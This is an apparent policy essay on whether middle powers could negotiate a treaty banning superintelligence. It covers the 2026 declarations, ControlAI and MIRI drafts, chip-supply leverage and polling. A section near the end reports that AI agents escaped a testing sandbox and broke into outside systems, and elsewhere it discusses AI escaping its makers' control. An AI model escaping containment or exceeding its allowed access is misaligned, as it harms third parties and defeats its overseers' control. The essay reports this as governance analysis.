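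The president of the European Commission signed that day, along with leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call remained open to others, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 a day later. Canada, Norway and South Africa had helped lead the landmine ban. Austria and Mexico, which did much of the work on the nuclear ban, were not among the first signatories.

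The call leaves companies to write their own protocols, asks UN members only to consider a new institution, and sets no limit on what anyone may build. This is weaker than the description in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), which says the call seeks binding international oversight.

According to Aguirre, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. According to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026), he promoted "Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. The weapons bans mostly lacked such support from manufacturers. But the executives asked for standards rather than a ban, and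 their companies were still building more capable models.

### A framework convention and the Paris Declaration

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets out principles, creates institutions, and leaves most detailed obligations to later agreements. Balakrishnan also wanted an international body to set technical standards for AI, and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. Garekar reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye similarly called for a common legal framework.

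Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt" because the superpowers are rivals and companies with frontier models have so much money at stake. These are good reasons to expect the United States and China to refuse a halt, but they do not show that other states should stop asking for one. The landmine campaigners also expected the main owners of landmines to refuse a ban.

A framework convention is more likely than a ban to include both superpowers because it requires little at first, but it is slow. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, and the first binding emissions targets took effect in 2005. Many AI researchers expect superintelligence in much less than 13 years.

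On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

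The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, compliance with national safety standards, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. The companies' most concrete promise was to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Other promises are more qualified. For example, companies will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in ways consistent with what they already do. The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

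That criticism is fair, but the declaration reached two of the leading American developers even though their government did not join. It aims for the safe adoption of AI, which assumes that development will continue, so a company could keep every promise in it and still build superintelligence.

Campaign groups want much more. The Future of Life Institute, the American organization that Aguirre leads, asked every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. It also wants a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. A country could adopt most of these measures without waiting for a treaty. More than 60 civil society organizations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre,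 *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

### ControlAI's campaign among legislators

ControlAI runs the most organized campaign for a ban treaty and has concentrated on members of parliament. It began in Britain with no political contacts. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts its staff at 9 to 15 people during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked directly on the British parliament.

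By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, by its own account (ControlAI, 2026). More than 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national security. The House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence. That month, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft to a cybersecurity bill.

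In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support the Artificial Superintelligence Bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced the bill on 8 September under a procedure for backbench MPs. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and backbench bills rarely become law without government support.

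The letter also asked Burnham to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and to build "a coalition of the willing". The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block an agreement there. A coalition could go ahead without them, but the letter does not explain how the coalition would affect states that refused to join.

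In Canada, ControlAI calls more explicitly for a treaty. Its *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 members of parliament and senators backed the statement at its launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The supporters include Liberals, Conservatives and a representative of the Bloc Québécois's MPs. ControlAI briefed more than 120 Canadian legislators in just over nine months. In a record published by the House of Commons of Canada, one witness urges a committee to recommend that Canada begin negotiations and recognize superintelligence as an extinction risk.

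These are quick results for a small organization, but legislators cannot convene a treaty conference. No government has yet invited others to sign a ban on superintelligence, the way Canada did with its landmine ban. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the September call and Canada signed the Paris Declaration, but neither document proposes a ban.

American legislators have also proposed a ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry. If passed, it would directly restrict the leading developers, which no treaty among other countries can do. But it would have to get through Congress and past a president who has been promoting the technology.

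### A treaty designed to pressure outsiders

ControlAI and another AI safety organization, Conjecture, have written a detailed plan for a treaty that middle powers could start by themselves. They argue that most of these countries can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. The remaining option, they say, is to ally with a superpower, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". A country that does this has to hope that its ally can control the AI and will still treat it well after becoming too strong for anyone to resist. The two organizations conclude that middle powers would do better to prevent superintelligence together.

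Their treaty combines a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence with penalties meant to make other states join that system. The verification rules would resemble those in a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the penalties are their own design.

| Conduct of a state outside the treaty | Response by the treaty's members |
|---|---|
| It does not join | They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to it, and imports of its AI services |
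| It pursues dangerous AI research without verification | They tighten export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation |
| Its research becomes extremely dangerous | They treat the research like an imminent armed attack and may claim a right of self-defense |

The treaty would define these red lines and the response to each in advance, so governments outside the treaty would know what to expect. Members would act together so that no single country faced all the retaliation. Trade restrictions on outsiders have some precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined.

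This plan works very differently from humanitarian disarmament. It hardly needs stigma, because an embargo can hurt a government that feels no shame. But its members would take on far more than members of the nuclear ban do, since each would have to be ready for economic conflict with the world's largest economies.

The self-defense clause is the weakest part legally. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before an imminent attack. Computer research in another country is far from being an armed attack or an imminent one. Members could agree to treat it as an attack, but their agreement could not take away the rights of a state outside the treaty.

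Conjecture and ControlAI defend such measures by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that two nuclear powers can deter each other for decades, but a country that automated AI research could keep increasing its lead until nobody could deter it. Much of their case depends on this prediction. If rivals could copy the leader's methods, or if shortages of chips and electricity slowed the leader down, the lead might not last and other states would have less reason to take such risks. Even then, a superintelligence might escape its makers' control, and a country that feared this would want to stop the research whoever was ahead.

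The treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. No signatory would have to impose sanctions before then, so a small country could sign early without confronting the United States with only a few partners. Conjecture and ControlAI think a group that large could put real pressure on a superpower. As the group grew, the superpowers would lose more by staying outside, until each saw an advantage in joining before its rival.

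### How close the September signatories come

The countries that signed the September call are the largest group of governments to have asked for international control of frontier AI, though they have not agreed to anything like this treaty. Their combined output and population give an idea of how hard the two thresholds would be to meet. The figures below are rounded 2025 estimates, with output at market exchange rates.

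| Country or group | Output (trillions of dollars) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.0 | 84 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 41 |
| Spain | 1.9 | 49 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 28 |
| Türkiye | 1.6 | 86 |
| Netherlands | 1.3 | 18 |
| Kenya and South Africa | 0.6 | 121 |
| The 12 other signatories | 3.6 | 69 |
| **All 20 signatories** | **18.1** | **496** |
| The 19 other EU members | 11.3 | 279 |
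| **Signatories and the whole EU** | **29.4** | **775** |
| World | 117 | 8,230 |
| Needed for 20 percent | 23.4 | 1,646 |

The 20 signatories have about 15 percent of the world's output and 6 percent of its population, so they would miss both thresholds. The European Commission's signature does not commit the EU's members, but if all 27 joined, the group would have about 25 percent of world output and 9 percent of world population. It would pass the economic test comfortably but have less than half the required population. If output were adjusted for local prices, these mostly rich countries would have a smaller share, and the economic test would be harder to pass too.

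Adding the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone, which signed only the Paris Declaration, would bring the group to about 32 percent of output but only 12 percent of population. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could make up the population shortfall by itself. Without India, the group would need several very large developing countries, such as any three of Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

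None of these will be easy to recruit. India has joined none of the three weapons bans. Brazil is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in 2026 after China revived its proposal for it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Russia and ten African countries are also founding members. Members could still join a ban, but China is already offering developing countries a place in AI governance, and a coalition of mostly rich countries would have to match that offer.

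A population threshold would make the treaty more representative, but population adds little to a coalition's power over AI developers. The Netherlands and Taiwan are the two places outside the United States whose companies matter most to the supply of AI chips, yet together they have only about 2 percent of the world's output and half a percent of its people. A coalition could meet both thresholds without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan and have much less leverage than its size suggests.

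### The MIRI draft and the case for partial adoption

MIRI is an American research group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the United States and China would lead. They would be the first members of an executive council governing the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

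The draft would prohibit developers from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing it would take to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods let developers do more with the same amount.

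Members would locate their existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. According to the draft, this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. People could keep using existing AI systems.

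*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, begins with an outright promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent its development in countries outside the treaty.

Scher and colleagues put the United States and China first because they lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests building a system of restraint around an agreement between the two superpowers, since each could bring in its allies. It warns that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer countries were clearly aligned with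 either side.

The superpowers' participation also matters for inspections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes verification as a key issue for any restriction, along with states' willingness to accept the monitoring it would require. Middle powers could inspect one another's data centers, but nobody is building frontier AI there. To learn what was happening in American and Chinese data centers, they would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and voluntary company disclosures. Detection matters more for superintelligence than for landmines because a single hidden project could defeat the ban, while a few hidden landmines change little.

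The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one reckless project outside the treaty could undo everyone else's caution. It also warns that AI researchers might move to countries outside the treaty, that companies there could undercut more careful competitors, and that members might secretly place their own research abroad. The team still argues that a treaty can work without every country if its members control the supply of chips.

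The argument starts from the small number of companies that can make advanced AI chips. A state without access to these chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and any chips it already had would gradually fail or become obsolete. Members of the agreement could offer it supervised use of their computing clusters if it joined, and block its AI services from their markets if it did not. If it still tried to build superintelligence, they could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralize its own clusters, and would face the same measures if it then tried to build superintelligence.

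This is a reasonable case for a treaty without a country like North Korea, but a much weaker one for a treaty without the United States. The MIRI team expects both superpowers to join early, and their membership, along with that of their close allies, would make it almost impossible for anyone else to build advanced chips. If middle powers began alone, the United States, which has most of the chip designers and leading AI developers, would be outside the agreement. But waiting for the superpowers is also a problem, because the draft's own backers acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

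### What middle powers control in the chip supply

Middle powers control several steps in making AI chips. The MIRI team describes those controlled by the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. German and Japanese companies are less well known but also hard to replace.

| Country | What its companies supply | What weakens its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on chips | Machines already installed would keep working for a time, and ASML relies on American components |
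| Germany | Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines, and Trumpf the lasers | Both affect chipmakers mainly through ASML |
| Japan | Several companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings that lithography needs | Customers can build up limited stocks |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | Micron, an American company, makes it too |
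| Taiwan | TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI processors | Taiwan depends on American arms for its defense against China, and TSMC also has factories in Arizona |

Of the countries on this list, only the Netherlands and Germany joined the September call. Japan signed the Paris text, but South Korea and Taiwan signed neither. Taiwan would also have trouble joining a UN treaty, because it is not a UN member and most governments do not recognize it as a state.

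If all five stopped supplying a superpower, they could probably slow it down a great deal, but they would not stop it at once, because its data centers would still be full of chips. China already faces a partial embargo. It has never been able to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and the MIRI team finds that China's efforts to replace each foreign step are slow. Yet Scher and colleagues put the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind the Americans. Chinese developers have been able to get some foreign chips, which a wider embargo would try to prevent, but six months is a short delay for such a long effort.

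An embargo against the United States would be harder to organize than the restrictions on sales to China, because US allies would be acting against Washington rather than at its urging. ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers would lose some of their most important customers and would presumably lobby their governments to refuse.

### What retaliation might look like

Leicht makes the most thorough case against this strategy in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. Leicht credits the plan by Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest about what middle powers would have to do, including threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Leicht argues that these demands also show why the plan would fail, because members would have no way to back down and each could gain a great deal by deserting the others. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have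 real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal".

The United States could respond by imposing tariffs or cutting off access to American AI, cloud services and chip design software. It could also threaten the alliances that protect most of these countries. Finland and the Baltic states, which gave up the landmine ban out of fear of Russia, are unlikely to risk American protection for a ban on AI. South Korea and Taiwan face threats of their own. China has less influence over their defense, but it buys many of their exports and dominates the supply of rare earth metals.

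Washington could punish some members less than others. It could offer the Netherlands an exemption from tariffs, or South Korea better access to AI, in exchange for leaving the coalition first. Each departure would increase the burden on those that remained. The plan's designers have acknowledged that their first version did not deal with this. They suggest heavy penalties for members that leave, and think a government would resist such offers if it really believed that superintelligence could lead to extinction or permanent domination by one country. Few governments seem to believe that yet, since in the strongest text any of them has signed, the signatories ask for testing and standards.

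Leicht doubts that even milder pressure from abroad would work. When foreign rules become too burdensome, an American developer can ask its government to intervene, and the US administration watches closely for attempts to regulate American technology companies. Leicht adds that public attempts from abroad to constrain the United States make Americans more suspicious of AI safety in general, and argues that middle powers should instead protect themselves against misuse and economic disruption. That would help them cope with advanced AI, but it would leave them exposed if a superpower lost control of a superintelligence.

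Forethought, a research organization, has proposed that middle powers use the same leverage to demand guaranteed access to frontier AI from the United States. In return, they would help it stay ahead of China. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They could later ask for a pause, but Forethought treats a pause as temporary and expects someone to build superintelligence eventually.

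A threat to sell to other customers is more credible than a threat to stop selling, because the companies would still be paid. But it is useless for a ban, since carrying it out would speed up another developer. A government that bargained for access would also gain an interest in American AI succeeding. Bargaining for access and pushing for a ban would use the same leverage, and a middle power would find it hard to do both.

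The leverage that countries have through the chip supply may not last. Scher and colleagues expect bottlenecks in the supply to loosen the longer an agreement takes, and Conjecture and ControlAI concede that economic isolation might fail once a superpower believed it was close to superintelligence. Leicht thinks countries might use their position in the chip supply despite the cost if the next few years go badly enough for them, but by then the superpowers might have enough chips of their own to withstand an embargo.

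## Whether a treaty among non-developers could stigmatize superintelligence

A treaty that middle powers wrote without the United States and China would probably depend on stigma, as the bans on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons did. A chip embargo could hurt even a government that didn't care about stigma, but few middle powers seem willing to impose one on either country. Nobody has tried such a treaty for AI, so the arguments draw on how the industry works and on what happened with those three kinds of weapons.

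### The argument that a ban would raise developers' costs

Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition to prohibit it everywhere. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, asks the United States to begin the same way, and suggests that a treaty's members use sanctions and export controls against outsiders. Andrea Miotti is the founder of ControlAI. Neither explains in detail how disapproval alone would change what a developer does. An argument that it would do so needs four premises:

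1. AI developers depend on things that other people can withhold, such as researchers' work, investors' money, customers and access to foreign markets.
2. Many of the people involved, including the developers' own leaders and scientists, already think superintelligence could be catastrophic.
3. A clear prohibition would turn this unease into costs, because anyone who worked for, financed or bought from a company pursuing superintelligence would have to justify it.
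4. The costs would be high enough to make developers stop.

Worry inside the AI industry is easy to document. Browne recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the physicists feared the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance about superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent.

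At the end of July 2026, leading scientists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined by 1,300 other people, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*. Campaigners against the earlier weapons had little such help from the people who made or used them. Some retired generals thought mines were useless, but Textron defended its cluster bomb even as it ended production.

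The heads of the companies have also called for limits. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

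None of them is offering to stop alone. Altman and Brockman's statement for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing common limits partly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offers to work on shared measures but points out that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

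These executives want an agreement in which each company slows down because its rivals do. A treaty among countries without a frontier developer cannot achieve that, since it binds none of the companies they are worried about. Campaigners can still quote the executives' fears about superintelligence, but those executives may be more afraid that a competitor will build it first.

The campaigners' own demand is also less absolute than the weapons bans. Browne was among more than 800 prominent people who signed a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives its text, which would allow governments to lift the ban once there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, promise never to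 use mines under any circumstances. Caution is a good reason for the difference, but it is harder to shame people for something they may be allowed to do later, and a developer can reply that it also has no plans to build superintelligence before it is safe.

### What voters say about a ban

Uneasy voters in the developers' home countries could apply political pressure. Most voters there want AI companies to slow down, but the share who want a ban depends on which other options a poll includes.

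Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* summarizes an early 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults. The other surveys below are American and date from 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) covers a poll on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The other two are *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Quinnipiac University Poll, and *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation.

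| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot | Should developing "smarter-than-human" models be banned? | 60% in favor |
| Common Dreams | Support for a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favor |
| Mousicos | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four options on the pace of development comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
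| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |

When the only choice is for or against, about three in five people or more oppose building superintelligence. When safety standards are also an option, only about one in five choose a ban. But that second question covered a broader ban, on any system more powerful than today's, and a ban on superintelligence alone might do better against standards. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, which is close to the demand in the 2025 statement. Many voters would probably accept a ban, but few seem to prefer it to every other form of control.

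A government that opposed a ban could also persuade some supporters to change their minds. In Herzog and colleagues' experiment on the nuclear ban, a single argument about rival nuclear powers cut support for joining by 17 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump already resists slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

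That argument may persuade fewer people than officials hope. In the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China. But 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), so voters who want restraint have no obvious way to vote for it.

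Opinion is less settled in continental Europe, where many of the treaty's likely members are. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which 41 to 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Overall, respondents wanted rules rather than bans. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, so domestic pressure would fall mostly on American developers.

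### No victims, and daily benefits

Landmine campaigners could photograph and count the people landmines had injured, but superintelligence does not exist, so it has injured nobody. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have already dismissed the harm from those weapons as futuristic, even though it is much easier to imagine someone being killed by a weapon that picks its own targets than by a computer program that does research.

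The same work also produces tools that people value. A ban on mines took nothing away from civilians, but Altman and Brockman credit AI with speeding up scientific discovery and helping find treatments for diseases. A government that signs a ban will have to explain why it is not opposing these benefits too. Some governments worry more about using too little AI than too much. Just Security describes Japan's AI law as a response to the fear of economic decline and of missing out on the technology.

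Supporters reasonably answer that people could keep using existing AI under a ban, much as armies that gave up dum-dum bullets still had ordinary ones. Miotti also draws a comparison with tobacco regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Tobacco lost much of its respectability while millions of people still enjoyed it, so a popular product can still be stigmatized. But the change took decades and followed a very large number of deaths.

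The line between useful AI and superintelligence is also hard to draw, because developers would reach superintelligence by improving useful AI. Mines are easier to identify, since an army officer can recognize one by sight. The Trump administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence," which makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on all AI.

### How much a defector could gain

Most armies could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much military strength, but a government that gave up superintelligence might lose the chance to dominate its rivals or risk being dominated by them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilizing advances in AI could "rupture the balance of power". Even Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* accepts that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive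 advantage.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, international relations researcher Muhammad Amir argues that states now associate AI with survival and military advantage, and that a pause would require each of them to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had. Amir adds that inspectors can examine the machines that enrich uranium, but the data, methods and skills behind AI are spread across the world economy. This exaggerates the difficulty of inspection, since frontier training still needs large, conspicuous data centers. But a treaty among non-developers would give its members no right to inspect those data centers.

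Miotti and Browne reply that no country has an interest in a system that nobody can control. The sponsor of the British bill to ban superintelligence, writing in PoliticsHome, warns that superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one whose developers made it. If they are right, no country would gain from building it.

The effect of stigma therefore depends largely on whether a government thinks it could control a superintelligence. A government that thinks it could will expect benefits large enough to outweigh a great deal of foreign disapproval, while one that thinks it couldn't has reason to stop even if nobody disapproves. Stigma would matter most to companies and to governments that were unsure. A treaty might also spread the belief that control is unlikely, but scientists could do that without one.

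Superintelligence may bring a smaller military advantage than governments expect, because most wars are limited and technology alone seldom decides them. But a government that overestimates the advantage will still race for it.

### One developer is enough

A partly successful landmine ban still saves lives because armies lay fewer mines, but if four out of five developers gave up superintelligence, the fifth could still build it.

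A ban that stopped only some developers could still be worth having, because fewer developers might mean less danger. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence. The chance that at least one of them would lose control would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If two of them stopped, it would fall to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

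The benefit shrinks if the developers that stop are the careful ones. If the two that dropped out had each had only a 2 percent chance of losing control, the total risk would fall from about 30 percent to 27. The risk could rise if their researchers and investors moved to the remaining three and sped them up. Stigma would probably stop the careful developers first, because a company whose leaders and staff already fear superintelligence will give in to disapproval sooner than one whose leaders do not.

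### What a signature would show

Most non-developers would give up very little by signing a ban. Latvia or Kenya could promise never to build superintelligence without changing its plans, so other governments would learn little from the promise. The same was true of many parties to the nuclear ban. Lithuania had no cluster munitions when it joined the treaty banning them, and it later became the first state to leave that treaty.

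A signature would be more informative from a country with something to lose. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the domestic prohibition that Browne wants could force a leading developer to move some of its research abroad. The Netherlands would give up a good deal if it joined a treaty that forbade assistance and accepted that supplying chipmaking machines counted as assistance. But Britain has rejected the bill for a domestic ban, and the Dutch government has so far supported only standards and safeguards.

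### The break-ins of 2026 as a substitute for victims

In the summer of 2026, campaigners gained evidence that an AI system could act against its makers' wishes outside a laboratory. OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported less than two weeks later that one of its experimental models had broken into outside systems.

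The closest parallel is the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, whose fallout alarmed people far away and helped bring about a pause in testing. The AI break-ins also began as tests and affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. But fallout got into milk, and parents could picture what it might do to a child, whereas none of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone.

Public opinion seems to have moved little. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March, before the break-ins. It also found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But more people worried most about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33 percent), which is the danger a ban on superintelligence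 mainly addresses. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll found that most Americans worried about models harming people on their own but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

Governments drew a similar conclusion. In September, Finland and Norway led a call for testing before release and reporting of serious incidents. When a model escapes from a test, the obvious remedy is to contain the next one better. The Just Security article calls the break-ins "an enormous wake-up call", but even it compares frontier research to work on dangerous pathogens, which scientists do in secure laboratories. Such rules would make the research both safer and easier to defend.

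The incidents have therefore done more for safety standards than for a ban. They may still help a ban later, because an agent has now actually ignored its limits and reached outsiders. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". The danger makes this sensible advice, but the history of these campaigns suggests that many governments will wait until somebody is hurt.

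### Five routes to a developer

Stigma would have little influence on the two governments that matter most, the United States and China. Foreign disapproval did not stop Russia from laying mines in Ukraine, and Trump has already rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China could praise a superintelligence ban while its companies kept training models, just as it praises nuclear abolition while adding warheads.

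The heads of AI companies may care more about their reputations, and they already justify themselves in public. But they started doing so without a treaty, so only a change in what they build would show that a treaty had any effect.

Domestic politics looks more promising than it did for nuclear weapons. Public anger helped turn France against landmines, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills against superintelligence in both the United States and Britain. A treaty would give the bills' sponsors an international standard to cite, but it could also embarrass them if voters came to see the ban as an attempt by other countries to hold America back. Public support also does not guarantee that a government will join a treaty. Japan has stayed out of the nuclear ban although most Japanese people wanted to join.

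Allies had some influence over cluster munitions, which the United States removed from Norway and Britain in 2010, but NATO's members united against the nuclear ban. They depend on the United States even more directly for AI. Miotti recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had to disable the models altogether. A country whose hospitals and ministries run on American AI would hesitate to provoke a similar order.

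The treaty could forbid its parties to assist anyone who builds superintelligence. Read strictly, this would stop them from hosting a foreign developer's data centers or servicing its chip suppliers' machines, so the treaty would affect outsiders even without an embargo. Several close American allies read the assistance clause in the cluster munitions ban loosely to allow joint operations with American forces, which suggests that the parties with the most to offer developers would read this one loosely too.

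Pressure from customers and lenders led companies to stop making cluster munitions when the weapons were a small part of their business. Textron stopped making its cluster bomb only after the US government had stopped buying it. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic make hardly anything except AI, and the US government wants them to stay ahead of China.

AI developers could give up superintelligence and still sell today's models. Their investors are the greater obstacle, because many have paid for a share in what the companies might build later. Investors who expect enormous profits will not divest just because a few pension funds do, and even the makers of cluster munitions kept most of their financing.

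Rules on market access may have more effect than lenders refusing to finance developers. An article in Just Security concedes that middle powers cannot regulate laboratories outside their territory. But companies often apply European rules worldwide to avoid making several versions of a product, and the article argues that strict European rules on the most advanced AI could spread this way. This works best for products sold in Europe. A developer that used a superintelligence only inside its own American data centers would have nothing to submit to a European regulator.

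Few people can do AI researchers' jobs, and companies compete to hire them, so they have more influence over their industry than factory workers have over landmine production. If enough of them refused to work on superintelligence, they could delay it, and a treaty might give them a shared reason to refuse. So far, the July signatories have asked for pacing rather than a ban.

AI researchers' influence may also be temporary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes among its measures the share of research and development that AI performs, and it describes AI as increasingly used to build its own successors. As that share grows, resignations threaten a developer less. If a campaign took ten years to win over researchers, developers might no longer depend on them by then.

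Customary law is the least promising of the five, because the United States and China would be both persistent objectors and the states most affected.

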